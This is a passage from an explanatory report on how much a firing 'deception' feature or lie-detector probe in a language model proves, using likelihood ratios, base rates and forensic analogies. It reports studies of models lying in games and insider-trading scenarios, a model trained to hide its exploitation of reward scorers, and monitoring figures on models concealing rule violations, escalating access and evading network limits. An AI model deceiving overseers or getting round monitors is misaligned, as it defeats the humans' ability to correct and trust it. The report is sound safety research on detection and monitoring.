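The same calculation for strong firing gives an LR of 420. Label error reduces the LR by two-thirds for a weak match and by less than a third for a strong one.

### Good scores for random networks

A high label score would be more reassuring if bad features rarely received one. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested the method on Pythia language models with between 70 million and about 7 billion parameters, and on copies that had learnt nothing because random numbers replaced their trained weights. They trained autoencoders on the originals and the copies, had Llama 3.1 70B label 100 features from each autoencoder, and scored the labels by fuzzing, which tests whether a judge can tell which tokens activate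 a feature.

The scores for the trained and random versions overlapped in the largest model, but the random versions did noticeably worse in the smallest. Heap and colleagues also ran a control in which every token entered the model as fresh random noise, even if the same word had appeared before. The control's scores were close to chance, so the test can at least detect features with no consistent relation to the text.

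The labels from the random networks may have been true. Their features tended to fire on a single token or a few, whereas features of trained models became less tied to particular tokens in later layers. A feature that fires on the word "lie" in a random network could get an accurate label and a high score, although the network has no concept of lying. Heap and colleagues think some features of trained models clearly reflect learned computation, and they do not conclude that autoencoders are useless. They recommend routinely comparing trained networks with random ones and directly measuring how abstract a feature is.

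Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained language model and randomized parts of the autoencoder instead. In one version, the features' directions started at random and had to stay close to where they started. GPT-4o-mini labelled 200 features from this restricted autoencoder and 200 from an ordinary one. For each feature, another copy of GPT-4o-mini used the label to sort 100 passages, half of which activated the feature. It was right 88% of the time for the restricted autoencoder and 90% for the ordinary one. The restricted autoencoder also did about as well on a test of causal editing, such as making the model place Paris in Japan while still treating its inhabitants as French speakers.

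Calling these features "random" somewhat overstates how restricted they were. Korznikov and colleagues required each direction to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point, which let it move by up to 37 degrees. A direction that moves this far can reach a similarity of 0.6 with a concept unrelated to its starting point, so training still had considerable room to make the features meaningful. In a stricter version, they fixed the encoder, which largely determines the text on which each feature fires, at random values. Only about 30% of the features in that version scored above 0.7, on a test where guessing would score 0.5. Ordinary training therefore does improve labels, though by less than one might think from the usual scores.

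Korznikov and colleagues also built artificial activations from 3,200 known features, so that they could count how many an autoencoder recovered. When some features were much more common than others, three of the four designs they tested found only 7% to 9% of the features, almost all among the most common. The fourth found 43%. Real activations may behave differently, but the result suggests that an autoencoder may have no separate feature for deception if deception rarely appears in the training text.

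These results limit how much a good score can raise the LR for a match. A score is evidence about whether the label is right, so it has its own LR. Suppose 95% of right labels and 80% of wrong ones pass the standard test. Passing then raises the probability that the label is right from 0.7 to only 0.73, and the LR for a match from 29 to 33.

### Features that pass harder checks

Some features have passed much more demanding tests. Templeton and colleagues started with a feature that fired on a misspelt variable, "rihgt", in a short Python program. To check whether it was specific to Python, they tried the same mistake in two other programming languages, and it fired there too. To check whether it responded to typing errors in general, they put "rihgt" into ordinary English directions, and it did not fire. It also fired on division by zero and on invalid inputs, where nothing was misspelt.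 Each test could have favoured a simpler explanation over theirs, which was that the feature represents errors in code.

Next they raised the feature's strength on correct code, and the model invented an error message. When they set it well below zero on faulty code, the model predicted the output the code would have produced without the bug. They concluded that the feature represents a broad range of errors in code, but suspected that many other features represent errors too.

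Ronge and colleagues, who set out to find weaknesses, also found features that held up. A different coffee feature, from a middle layer of the same model, fired on coffee in English, German and Japanese. Its activation rose steadily across four groups of sentences, ordered from least to most related to coffee. When they amplified it, the model's answer about its favourite drink changed from a margarita to coffee. A feature with a much more abstract label, "expressions of regret, mourning, and sadness", also passed. The two coffee features have almost the same label, and the researchers learned only by testing them that one also fires on coffins.

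Automatic tests can include some of this rigour. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) bases each label on passages that activate the feature weakly as well as strongly, then tests the label on separate articles. The test includes random passages and passages that activate a feature with a similar direction but not the labelled feature. Two language models write the labels and each tests the other's, so a label passes only if it works for a model that didn't write it.

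*Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* proposes another test, for labels that are true of a feature but equally true of its neighbours. In a set of 722 features that experts had labelled by hand, 101 had the label "plural nouns". In the test, a judge uses a feature's label to pick between a passage that activates that feature and one that activates a similar feature instead. A label that fits both equally well scores about 0.5, however accurate it is. The test takes around 32 times as much work as the usual score, which is a serious problem for a million features but trivial for the five or ten that a safety case relies on.

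Passing a harder test is stronger evidence that a label is correct, because wrong labels rarely pass. If 90% of correct labels pass such a test but only 20% of wrong ones do, a pass raises the probability that the label is correct from 0.7 to 0.91. The likelihood ratio for a match in the running example then rises from 29 to 61.

Novels about liars and news reports about fraud supply plenty of difficult negatives for a deception feature. Positives are harder to get, because a real case of deception by a model is harder to produce than the bugs Templeton and colleagues could write.

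## How well do features labelled "deception" track deception?

Fingerprint examiners did well but made mistakes when researchers tested them on prints of known origin, although the US Department of Justice had once called their method infallible. PCAST reviewed those tests in 2016 and concluded that the rate of false matches could be as high as 1 in 306 on the FBI's figures and 1 in 18 on another crime laboratory's. Even if examiners never missed a true match, nobody could safely claim a likelihood ratio (LR) above 306 from the FBI's figures or above 18 from the other laboratory's.

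PCAST's standard covers every forensic method that compares the features of two samples, such as fingerprints, bullets or hairs. PCAST holds that a similarity between two samples "has no probative value" until someone has measured how often the method is wrong. It quotes a judge in an early DNA case, who observed that a jury told only of a match cannot know whether the pattern is as common as pictures with two eyes or as unique as the Mona Lisa.

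The testers must know the right answers and keep them from the examiners. The samples must resemble those in real cases, because error rates for clean, fully scanned fingerprints don't apply to smudged partial ones. The testers must also settle their analysis plan in advance and have no stake in the result, and separate groups must reach similar conclusions. Past casework can't replace these tests, because mistakes in it can go undiscovered. A former head of the FBI's fingerprint unit testified to an error rate of one in 11 million by assuming that the one mistake the FBI knew of was the only one in its 11 million identifications.

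PCAST also measures the strength of a match by its likelihood ratio (LR), and it requires an allowance for small samples. A method that raises no false alarms in 100 independent tests could still have an actual false-alarm rate of 3%, and after only 10 such tests the rate could be 26%. A developer whose deception feature never fires on 100 harmless transcripts can therefore claim an LR of at most about 33. To support a false-alarm rate of one in 1,000, the developer would need about 3,000 harmless transcripts on which the feature never fires.

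PCAST's phrase "no probative value" is a little too strong, because the likelihood ratio of an untested method is unknown, which is different from being 1. But PCAST was writing about criminal trials, and it accepts that police may follow leads from exploratory methods too weak for court. Similarly, a deception feature firing may be reason enough to read a transcript, but a team that cites the firing in a safety case needs to know how often the feature fires when the model is deceptive and how often it fires when the model is not.

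### Lies that left the features silent

Of the studies discussed here, the one by DeLeeuw and colleagues comes closest to testing labelled deception features one at a time. They adapted the party game Secret Hitler, in which players with hidden loyalties try to get a leader elected or prevent it. Each model read an invented record of the earlier rounds, in which it was secretly the leader of the Fascist side. Other players then asked it which side it was on. An honest answer would probably lose the game. The rules forbade lying, but nobody enforced them, and the model was prompted to play ruthlessly.

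All 38 models lied at least once. Models played between 2 and 30 games each, so the study gives little evidence of how often any one of them lies. It meets one of PCAST's conditions very well, because the prompt states which side the model is on and the model either admits this in its speech or doesn't.

DeLeeuw and colleagues then examined the features of one of these models, Gemma 2, while it lied. Features labelled "deception and betrayal" and "deception and manipulation" were inactive during most of the lies, as were the two for political falsehoods and news misinformation. Only a feature for secrecy in interactions activated reliably.

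One likely reason is that lies seldom mention deception. "I am a Liberal" is about party membership, even when the speaker is lying. The passages used to label a feature "deception and betrayal" probably describe deception openly, as novels and court reports do. Such a feature could fire on a story about a liar but not on a competent lie. This can't be the whole explanation, however, because the features for evasion and secrecy in Claude Mythos Preview fired on a plan that mentioned neither.

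An LR can't be calculated from the study, because it gives no firing rates and has no honest games for comparison. The features did not fire in most of the lies, which suggests a hit rate below a half, but a feature with a low hit rate can still provide strong evidence when it fires. A feature that fired in 5% of lies and in one harmless transcript in 10,000 would have an LR of 500.

The secrecy feature may be much weaker evidence, although it fired reliably. The prompt is full of secret roles and hidden loyalties, so the feature might have fired whatever the model said. The researchers could easily check this by making the model a Liberal and having the other players ask the same question, so that "I am a Liberal" would be true while most of the transcript stayed the same. In a hypothetical case where the feature fired in 95% of the lying games and 90% of the honest ones, its likelihood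 ratio would be 1.06.

The steering experiments used a different model, Llama 3.3 70B. DeLeeuw and colleagues turned more than 100 features up or down, and even at either extreme, the model kept lying about which side it was on. With the same method, they could stop the model from mentioning bananas by adjusting a banana feature.

DeLeeuw and colleagues also report some exceptions. Suppressing three features at once occasionally prevented the lie, but it badly damaged the model's coherence. Turning up a feature for "articles and linking words in formal declarations" produced guilty confessions in the style of a public apology. Turning up "people falling for deception or trickery" could make the model lie on prompts it otherwise answered honestly. This last result suggests that at least one label was related to the behaviour, though perhaps only because the feature primed the model with the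 topic of trickery. They also concede that the features responsible for lying may be so involved in playing the game that suppressing them disrupts both.

The steering results undermine the claim that these features cause the model to lie, and with it any plan to make a model honest by switching them off. They don't lower the LR of a match, because a feature can indicate deception without causing it.

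### Features chosen by comparison

Researchers can also ignore the labels, compare a model's activity in two sets of transcripts, and pick out the features that differ most. DeLeeuw and colleagues tried this with 149 prompts that put a Llama model in the position of a stockbroker with inside information. They sorted the responses by whether the model made the trade, found the trade without making it, or did neither, a group they called refusals. In their plots, features separated the trades from the refusals fairly clearly. The researchers present this as a success for unlabelled features where labelled ones had failed.

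However, the test compared trading with refusing, and a model can make an illegal trade without lying to anyone. In the study that inspired the test, the model lied afterwards, when it hid the reason for the trade from its manager. The labels of the most discriminating features include "financial trading transactions", "securities market regulation" and "trade execution code patterns", which suggests that these features track trading rather than deception. They would presumably fire just as readily for a broker making a lawful trade, so their firing is not evidence of deception.

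*43 SAE features differentiate concealment from confession*, a LessWrong post, comes closer to the right comparison. It uses a version of Llama 3.3 70B trained to exploit flaws in the systems that score AI answers and to hide that it was doing so. A public dataset contains 3,573 pairs of answers to the same prompts, with one answer in each pair concealing the model's objective and the other confessing it. The author ran both answers through the model, averaged the activity over each, and tested all 65,536 features in a dictionary for a difference between the concealing and confessing answers.

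Because so many tests would produce some differences by chance, the author required a p-value below about 0.0000008, which is 0.05 divided by the number of features. The post reports that 43 features passed, although one of the five it lists has a p-value above the limit. The feature with the smallest listed p-value, about 5 in $10^{30}$, fired on stock phrases such as "As an AI language model, I'm designed to". Another fired on praise for the question. Both are plausible ways of dodging a question, but honest assistants use both too. A labeller would have had no reason to call either feature "deception", so a search for that word would have missed them.

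A tiny p-value shows that a difference almost certainly exists, but with thousands of examples even a small difference can produce one. The LR depends on how large the difference is. Suppose that the activations in concealing answers and in confessions form two bell curves of equal width, with their centres $d$ standard deviations apart. If the threshold is set so that 1% of confessions exceed it, the LR for exceeding it is

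$$\mathrm{LR} = \frac{\Phi(d - 2.33)}{0.01}$$

where $\Phi(x)$ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below $x$. The p-value and the sample size imply that $d$ is about 0.27 for the stock-phrase feature, so about 2% of concealing answers would exceed the threshold and the LR would be about 2. Real activations are less regular than bell curves, so this is only a rough figure, but it is a long way from what 5 in $10^{30}$ might suggest.

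The difference also disappeared when the analysis included the whole conversation instead of only the answer, and when it used a second dataset about the same model exploiting its scorers. The praise feature already showed half the difference in the original Llama model, which had not had the deceptive training, so the feature partly detects the wording of the answers rather than anything the training added.

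### Detectors trained on known lies

Cundy and Gleave provide the best available data on error rates, though for a trained detector rather than a labelled feature. Their dataset, DolusChat, contains about 65,000 questions, each with a truthful answer and a deceptive one. In one example, an AI system runs an entertainment app that has recommended unsuitable content to children. The chief financial officer asks whether anything unusual has happened lately, and the deceptive answer is no. An answer counts as deceptive only if it contradicts information the model has been given, so the right classification is rarely in doubt.

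Their main detector scores an answer by computing a weighted sum of Llama 3.1 8B's raw activations at the end of the answer, with weights learned from about 3,000 of the labelled pairs. The LR depends heavily on the score at which the user sets the detector to raise an alarm.

| False-alarm rate | Share of lies caught | LR for an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | More than half | More than 500 |
| 1% | About 90% | About 90 |
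| More than 10% | More than 99% | Less than 10 |

The middle row happens to have the same rates as the running example does against ordinary work. The other rows show that a detector's LR depends on its threshold, so quoting "the LR" without the threshold would be misleading. A developer who wants to catch nearly every lie has to accept that each alarm is weak evidence.

Cundy and Gleave also faced PCAST's small-sample problem. They set the detector's threshold using about 300 examples. At a threshold that produced no false alarms on those examples, the detector caught 50% to 60% of the lies. No false alarms in 300 tests is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of 1%, which would support a likelihood ratio of only 50 to 60. They could estimate the rate at near 0.1% because they had tens of thousands more examples to test.

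All these rates are for the detector that used raw activations. A second detector used the highest, lowest and average activation of each of the 1,598 keyword-matched features over the answer. Cundy and Gleave report an AUC of 0.903 for this detector, against 0.993 for the one using raw activations. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen lie scores higher than a randomly chosen truthful answer, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The feature-based detector also did worse when both were trained on only 300 examples.

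An AUC doesn't determine an LR. A detector that flagged 81% of lies and no truthful answers would have an AUC of about 0.90, and so would one that flagged every lie and 19% of truthful answers. An alarm from the first would be conclusive, while an alarm from the second would have an LR of about 5. To get from one measure to the other, we need an assumption about how the scores are distributed. If they form two bell curves of equal width, as before, then

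$$\mathrm{AUC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{d}{\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

For the raw activations, this gives a hit rate of 87% at a false-alarm rate of 1%, close to the 90% that Cundy and Gleave found. For the 1,598 features, it gives a hit rate of about 31% at the same false-alarm rate, so the likelihood ratio (LR) is about 31.

The classifier's LR of 31 is respectable, but the labels only determined which features it used. It learned its weights from thousands of answers already marked as true or false. Since the keywords included "truth", "honest" and "sincere", some of the features may well have counted against a lie when they fired. The result therefore doesn't show how much weight a safety team should give to a single one of the 1,598 features firing. It is also unclear whether the labels helped, and testing that would require training the same classifier on 1,598 features picked at random.

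Other models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, wrote the answers in DolusChat, so the researchers recorded Llama's activations while it processed lies it had not written. Its activations might be much the same when it writes the lies itself, but these rates do not show that.

The best published rates come from linear probes, the same simple type of detector that Cundy and Gleave trained on raw activations. In 2025 Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues trained linear probes to detect strategic deception. Cundy and Gleave report that these probes caught between 95% and 99% of deceptive answers with a false-alarm rate of 1%, which gives an LR of at least 95. But Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues set the 1% rate on chat unrelated to deception, so the LR applies only when the rival explanation is ordinary chat, not harmless talk of fraud or betrayal.

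### From one kind of lie to another

The hit rate is also specific to the lies it was measured on. Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026), in *Beyond Liars' Bench*, trained detectors on 1,000 examples from DolusChat and tested them on four other kinds of lie. In the first, a model tries to convince a user of something false about itself, such as that it is human. In the second, it denies knowing the user's gender, which it was trained to keep secret. The other two involve dangerous subjects such as biological weapons, where the model either picks an answer it has shown it knows to be wrong or claims not to know something it knows.

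Moustafa and colleagues compared detectors built on SAE features with detectors built on raw activations, both from the same layer of Gemma 2 27B. The table gives the results for their simplest trained detector, with Cundy and Gleave's results in the top row. Moustafa and colleagues did not report false-alarm rates, so the likelihood ratios are estimates from the bell-curve formula at a false-alarm rate of 1%.

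| Lies tested | AUC, SAE features | Estimated LR | AUC, raw activations | Estimated LR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DolusChat, as in training | 0.903 | 31 | 0.993 | 87 |
| False claims about itself | 0.67 | 4.4 | 0.67 | 4.4 |
| Denying the user's gender | 0.46 | 0.7 | 0.51 | 1.1 |
| Wrong answers on dangerous subjects | 0.48 | 0.8 | 0.48 | 0.8 |
| Denying dangerous knowledge | 0.31 | 0.1 | 0.35 | 0.2 |

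The top row comes from a different model and from detectors trained on more examples, so the change in the kind of lie does not account for the whole drop. Among the lower rows, which are directly comparable, using features instead of raw activations makes little difference. Moustafa and colleagues conclude that sparse features mostly preserve whatever signal was already in the activations, although they had expected the features to isolate deception more cleanly.

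Their results also show why PCAST insists on the false-alarm rate. In a second model, Mistral Small, one detector caught 97% of the lies in which the model made false claims about itself, but the detector's AUC was only 0.62. On the bell-curve assumption, it must also have flagged about 93% of the truthful answers, which gives an LR of about 1.05.

The AUCs in the bottom row of the table are well below 0.5, which means the detectors tended to score lies as more honest than truthful answers. An alarm from such a detector would be evidence that the model was telling the truth. In Mistral Small, most of the detectors had AUCs between 0.12 and 0.19 on this kind of lie, and the benchmark's original developers had found an AUC of 0.12 with a Llama model.

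Moustafa and colleagues infer that a model represents a direct fabrication in the opposite way to a false denial of dangerous knowledge. A simpler explanation may be that the detector had learned to associate a cautious tone with honesty. Such a detector would classify a false denial of knowing how to make a weapon as honest, because it sounds like a well-behaved assistant declining a bad request, and a truthful admission as deceptive, because it sounds like misbehaviour. Either way, the detector was responding to something that went with lying in DolusChat and with honesty in these cases.

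When the researchers trained and tested a detector on the same kind of lie, it did far better, with AUCs of 0.94 and 0.95 for denied knowledge in Mistral Small. So the activations contain information that separates these lies from honest answers. But a developer needs known examples of a particular kind of lie to train a detector for it. Mixing several kinds of lie in the training data didn't solve this problem. Moustafa and colleagues trained separate detectors on fabrications, exaggerations and omissions, and another on all three. The best detector varied from test to test, but it was never the one trained on all three.

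For a safety case, the most important distinction is probably whether a model was instructed to lie or did so without instruction. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) tested detectors on both kinds of lie, using Llama models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. The detectors separated deceptive from truthful answers with AUCs between 0.90 and 1.00 when an added instruction had prompted the deception, but between 0.53 and 0.72 when there was no such instruction.

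A detector may do well on instructed lies because it detects the instruction to lie. In *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?*, Long, Fu and colleagues (2025) gave models simple factual statements and asked whether they were true. They told the model to be honest in one prompt, used a neutral second prompt, and in a third told the model that it was a dishonest assistant and must answer incorrectly. They found that some SAE features changed consistently under the dishonest prompt, and they suggest using these features in future deception detectors. Such a feature could have a very high likelihood ratio on this experiment's transcripts.

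But the prompts differ as well as the answers, and the researchers recorded the features just before the model answered. A feature that represented "I have been told to be dishonest" would produce the same result. The experiment allows a better test because the models did not always obey. Llama 3.1 8B still answered about 10% of the simplest statements correctly under the dishonest prompt. If a feature fires as often for those correct answers as for the lies, it is tracking the instruction, and its LR for lying would be close to 1 once the instruction is known.

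We can put a rough number on what this does to a match. The hit rate is an average over kinds of deception, just as the false-alarm rate is an average over kinds of harmless text. Suppose that a feature fires in 1% of harmless transcripts, 90% of instructed lies and 2% of spontaneous ones. If a share $s$ of the lies in actual use are instructed, then

$$\mathrm{LR} = \frac{0.9\,s + 0.02\,(1-s)}{0.01}$$

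A test set of only instructed lies gives a likelihood ratio (LR) of 90. If one lie in ten is instructed, the LR falls to about 11, and if one in 100 is, it falls to about 3. A safety case is usually concerned with models that deceive people without being told to, and the LR for that kind of deception is 2, however many instructed lies the developer tested. Using the LR from instructed lies in such a case is, in PCAST's terms, like applying an error rate measured on clean fingerprint scans to smudged prints.

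The same caution applies to detection methods. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues added the question "Was your last response deceptive?" to the conversation, filled in the answer "No", and used a probe to read the model's activity at that point. The probe worked almost perfectly on their own examples. Moustafa and colleagues trained a detector on the same principle, but its AUCs for the four kinds of lie in Mistral Small ranged from 0.12 to 0.55. Cundy and Gleave, whose detector did so well on DolusChat, say that more research is needed before anyone relies on lie detectors to generalise.

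The feature in the running example fired in a setting even less like these tests. An agent was running commands on a computer during a long task, whereas the lies in these studies are mostly short answers to questions. To measure the feature's hit rate, a developer would need many transcripts of agents known to have hidden what they were doing, but clear cover-ups are too rare in ordinary use to provide enough. A developer could instead set up situations that tempt a model to hide something, but would then have to show that the resulting cover-ups activate the same features as those that arise in ordinary use.

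## How does the base rate change what a match means?

Even if a developer knew a feature's hit rate exactly, most of the transcripts that activate the feature would be harmless, because clear cover-ups are rare.

Suppose that 10 of the team's 1,000,000 transcripts contain concealment. The feature in the running example fires in 90% of deceptive transcripts and 1% of ordinary ones, which gives a likelihood ratio (LR) of 90. If the team runs it over all the transcripts, it fires in 9 of the 10 that contain concealment and in about 10,000 of the other 999,990. Of the roughly 10,009 flagged transcripts, 9 contain concealment, or about 0.09%.

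The odds formula gives the same answer. The prior odds are 1 to 99,999, so even after the match multiplies them by 90, they are only about 1 to 1,111.

The table repeats the calculation for higher base rates. The last column uses the mixed rival, in which one harmless transcript in 50 is about deception and the LR is about 45.

| Base rate | Real cases flagged | Harmless transcripts flagged | Share of flags that are real | Share against the mixed rival |
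|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 9 | 10,000 | 0.09% | 0.05% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 900 | 9,990 | 8.3% | 4.4% |
| 1 in 10 | 90,000 | 9,000 | 91% | 83% |

With an LR of 90, a flag is more likely right than wrong only if more than about one transcript in 91 contains deception.

*Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) gives a similar example for defences against fraud. A defence that stops 90% of attacks and wrongly blocks 1% of harmless interactions is right in 47.6% of its interventions if one interaction in 100 is an attack, but in only 8.3% if one in 1,000 is. Cutting its false-alarm rate by a factor of ten, to 0.1%, would raise the 8.3% to 47.4%. The defence's AUC is the same at either base rate, so a developer who reports only the AUC leaves out what someone reading an alarm most needs to know, which is how likely the alarm is to be correct.

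Requiring stronger evidence helps up to a point. In the running example, strong firing occurs in 60% of deceptive transcripts and 0.1% of ordinary ones. If the team flags only strong firing, it gets 6 real cases and about 1,000 false alarms, so 0.6% of the flags are real. But it misses 4 of the 10 real cases instead of one. *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (2025) examines the same trade-off for systems that flag people who match several suspicious attributes. As the required number of matches rises, false alarms fall very fast, but eventually the system misses so many real targets that the share of correct flags rises more slowly.

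A flag that is almost always wrong can still help the team choose what to read. The team would read about 1,100 flagged transcripts for each real case it found, compared with 100,000 if it read transcripts at random.

### When both explanations are rare

In 1999 a court convicted Sally Clark, a British woman, of murdering her two babies. Her defence argued largely that they had died naturally. The paediatrician Roy Meadow testified that the chance of two cot deaths (sudden infant deaths with no known cause) in a family like hers was about 1 in 73 million, a figure he reached by treating the two deaths as independent.

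Cot deaths in the same family almost certainly aren't independent. *Beyond reasonable doubt*, in the mathematics magazine Plus, sets out Ray Hill's estimate that a baby whose sibling died of cot death is 10 to 22 times more likely than average to die the same way. With a chance of 1 in 1,303 for a first cot death and roughly 1 in 100 for a second, two occur in about one family in 130,000. England and Wales had about 650,000 births a year, so one would expect around five such families a year, whereas Meadow's figure implied one a century.

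But 1 in 130,000 still sounds damning, and correcting the arithmetic doesn't remove the more basic mistake. Mothers who murder two babies are also extremely rare. Either explanation fully accounts for two deaths, so the deaths alone have an LR of 1, and the posterior odds are simply the prior odds:

$$\frac{P(\text{two cot deaths} \mid \text{two deaths})}{P(\text{two murders} \mid \text{two deaths})} = \frac{P(\text{two cot deaths})}{P(\text{two murders})}$$

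The Royal Statistical Society made this point in a press release about the case. For a single death, Cosmos compares Hill's figure of 1 in 21,700 for infant homicide with about 1 in 1,300 for cot death, which makes cot death 17 times more likely. For two deaths, Hill estimated that cot deaths were 4.5 to 9 times more likely than murders.

A note on the case from the Max Planck Institute for Astronomy (MPIA) cites other estimates, including research suggesting that about a third of double infant deaths are murders and an estimate that murder is two to ten times more likely than cot death. Odds of ten to one in favor of murder would still leave a 9% chance of innocence, and all of these odds are far below 73 million to one. A higher court quashed the conviction in 2003, after it emerged that a pathologist had withheld evidence.

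A safety team makes Meadow's mistake, which lawyers call the prosecutor's fallacy, if it reports that a feature fires in only 1% of harmless transcripts and leaves the reader to conclude that the model was probably deceiving someone. Concealment may be far rarer than harmless firing. Even if the feature fired in one harmless transcript in a million, the team's transcripts would produce about one false alarm alongside the 9 real cases, and a flag would be right 90% of the time. With only one real case in a million transcripts, the same feature would be wrong slightly more often than right.

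### Flagging the top 1%

When Anthropic monitored the training of Claude Mythos Preview, it flagged a transcript if a feature's peak activation reached the top 1% of a calibration set. If that set resembles the harmless transcripts under review, about 1% of harmless transcripts will be flagged. The hit rate cannot exceed 1, so the likelihood ratio (LR) of a flag cannot exceed about 1/0.01, or 100. At a base rate of 10 in a million, only about 0.1% of flags would be correct even if a feature reached this limit.

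The limit depends on what is in the calibration set, and Anthropic does not describe its contents. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026) also scores each transcript by its peak, but sets the threshold using transcripts known to be harmless. At the 1% setting, one monitor flagged 38 of 3,846 harmless transcripts. Another, a language model that gives whole-number scores, flagged only 23 because many transcripts had tied scores and no threshold came closer to 1%.

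A threshold set on one group of harmless transcripts may give a different false-alarm rate on another. In *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, Gao (2026) monitored an AI agent's activations to predict whether it would obey malicious instructions hidden in its tool results. Thresholds intended to give false alarms in 10% of cases gave them in 18.7% and 20.0% of test cases. A similar proportional increase would raise a 1% false-alarm rate to about 2% and halve the highest possible likelihood ratio (LR) from 100 to 50.

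Small calibration sets are another source of error. Gao uses a standard formula for the number $m$ of independent harmless cases that a developer needs before it can set any threshold with a guaranteed false-alarm rate of at most $\alpha$:

$$m \geq \frac{\log \delta}{\log(1-\alpha)}$$

Here $\delta$ is the accepted risk that the guarantee fails. With $\delta$ at 5%, guaranteeing a false-alarm rate of 5% requires 59 cases, and guaranteeing a rate of 1% requires 299.

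The hit rate may also be far below 1 at such a strict threshold. One of Gao's monitors had an AUC of 0.92, but at a threshold meant to give 5% false alarms, it caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent obeyed the instructions. Gao had planned on at least 40 such cases and considers the evidence insufficient, but the result is still a reason not to assume that the LR is close to its limit.

Anthropic did not stop at the flags. It used Claude to sort the flagged transcripts into clusters, discarded the uninteresting ones, such as reading or fiction about the concept, and looked for concerning behaviour in the rest. People then read the worst clusters. Each of these steps changes the LR in the same way:

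$$\mathrm{LR}_{\text{after}} = \mathrm{LR}_{\text{before}} \times \frac{P(\text{kept} \mid \text{real case, flagged})}{P(\text{kept} \mid \text{false alarm})}$$

In the running example with the mixed rival, about half of the false alarms come from harmless text about deception. If the team could remove all of those and keep every real case, the LR would rise from about 45 to about 92. If the same proportion held among Anthropic's flags, removing them would raise the highest possible LR from 100 to about 200.

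The extra weight comes from reading the transcript, since the feature itself is no better at distinguishing lying from reading a spy novel. The filter can also remove real cases. If a model misled its user while summarising a fraud trial, the transcript might be grouped with harmless summaries and discarded with them. Anthropic does not report how many transcripts each step removed, or test the steps on known cases, so outsiders cannot calculate the likelihood ratio for the few episodes it describes.

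In a different pipeline, Claude Opus 4.6 reads the text of internal transcripts instead of their features. Anthropic reports that the second stage of this pipeline discards 95% of what the first stage flags. When Anthropic hid five transcripts from a red-teaming exercise in a day's traffic, the second stage surfaced four of them. If nearly all the ordinary flags were false alarms, the second stage has an LR of about 0.8/0.05, or 16. But because the test used only five transcripts, the true share of such transcripts that the second stage surfaces could be as low as about 30%, which would give an LR of 6.

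Adding a second stage this good after the feature in the running example would leave about 7 real cases and 500 false alarms. People could read that many transcripts, but 98% or 99% of them would still be harmless.

### Which transcripts to count

The base rate of 10 in a million is close to a real figure. Anthropic reports that early versions of Mythos Preview broke a rule and then tried to conceal it in fewer than 0.001% of interactions during internal testing, or fewer than 10 in a million. It also gives rates for several related behaviours. The last column of this table shows how often a flag would be correct if a feature for each behaviour had a hit rate of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 1%.

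| Behaviour | Counted per | Reported rate per million | Share of flags that would be real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear cover-ups | Claude Code transcript | Under 1 | Under 0.009% |
| Clear dishonesty | Completion | Under 2 | Under 0.02% |
| Concealing a rule violation | Interaction in internal testing | Under 10 | Under 0.09% |
| Trying to get round restrictions | Completion | Under 100 | Under 0.9% |
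| Trying to get round network limits | Training episode | About 500 | 4.3% |
| Escalating its access when blocked | Training episode | About 2,000 | 15% |

These rates include only the cases that Anthropic's monitoring found. If the monitoring catches half of all cases, the true rates are twice as high. This matters most for concealment, because a model that hides its actions well also hides them from the monitoring used to estimate the base rate.

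The table also mixes units. A completion is a single response by the model, and a long transcript may contain dozens. If two completions in a million are dishonest and each transcript contains 50 completions, up to 100 transcripts in a million could contain dishonesty. Anthropic's method flags whole transcripts, so the base rate and the false-alarm rate should both be per transcript.

Reported rates for other models are broadly similar. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 5 tried to get round restrictions or reach services illegitimately in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions, a rate comparable to that of Claude Mythos 5. SecurityBrief New Zealand reports that OpenAI monitored tens of millions of internal coding sessions over five months. About 1,000 sessions set off moderate alerts, or at most 100 in a million, and none set off the most serious alerts. Many of the moderate alerts came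 from employees deliberately testing the system, so those should not count towards the rate for ordinary use.

A base rate averaged over all transcripts can be badly wrong for a particular one, because deception may be much more common on some tasks than on others. *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, published by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, reports that its author has never seen Anthropic's models lie in a clear and obviously intentional way, but that extremely misleading outputs are quite common on very hard tasks. The base rate therefore depends on what counts as deception as well as on the task.

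Suppose 10,000 of the team's million transcripts are of very hard tasks whose results are difficult to check, and these contain 9 of the 10 real cases. If the feature's rates are the same in both groups, a flag on one of the hard tasks is right 7.5% of the time, and a flag on any other transcript is right about 0.009% of the time. The overall figure of 0.09% is about 80 times too low for the hard tasks and ten times too high for the rest.

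The team should therefore use the base rate for the kind of task that produced the match, as long as it has enough transcripts of that kind to estimate it. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* recommends dividing results by the action requested and reporting them for a range of plausible base rates. Every transcript is unusual in some respect, so the team could keep dividing indefinitely, but each division leaves fewer real cases to count. Nine cases among 10,000 transcripts already give only a rough estimate. The false-alarm rate also has to come from the same kind of task. If hard tasks often lead a model to discuss workarounds and hidden errors, the feature may fire on them more often for harmless reasons, which would remove some of the apparent gain.

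### The prior for a model

A safety case usually needs a different prior, the probability that the model is disposed to deceive. Counting transcripts does not supply this probability, because they all come from the same model, and there are few earlier models to count. Anthropic instead argues from its experience with earlier models. It believes they were not capable of hiding coherent misaligned goals across so much use, so warning signs would have appeared if they had such goals. Because it saw none, it has a "moderately strong prior belief" that similar training did not give Mythos Preview such goals either. It is less confident about Mythos Preview than about earlier models because Mythos Preview is so much more capable than its predecessor.

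Direct tests help, but their results have the same ambiguity that made internal evidence attractive. UK AISI found that neither Mythos Preview nor Claude Opus 4.7 spontaneously tried to sabotage safety research, but also that every model it tested could reliably distinguish its test scenarios from real use when asked to.

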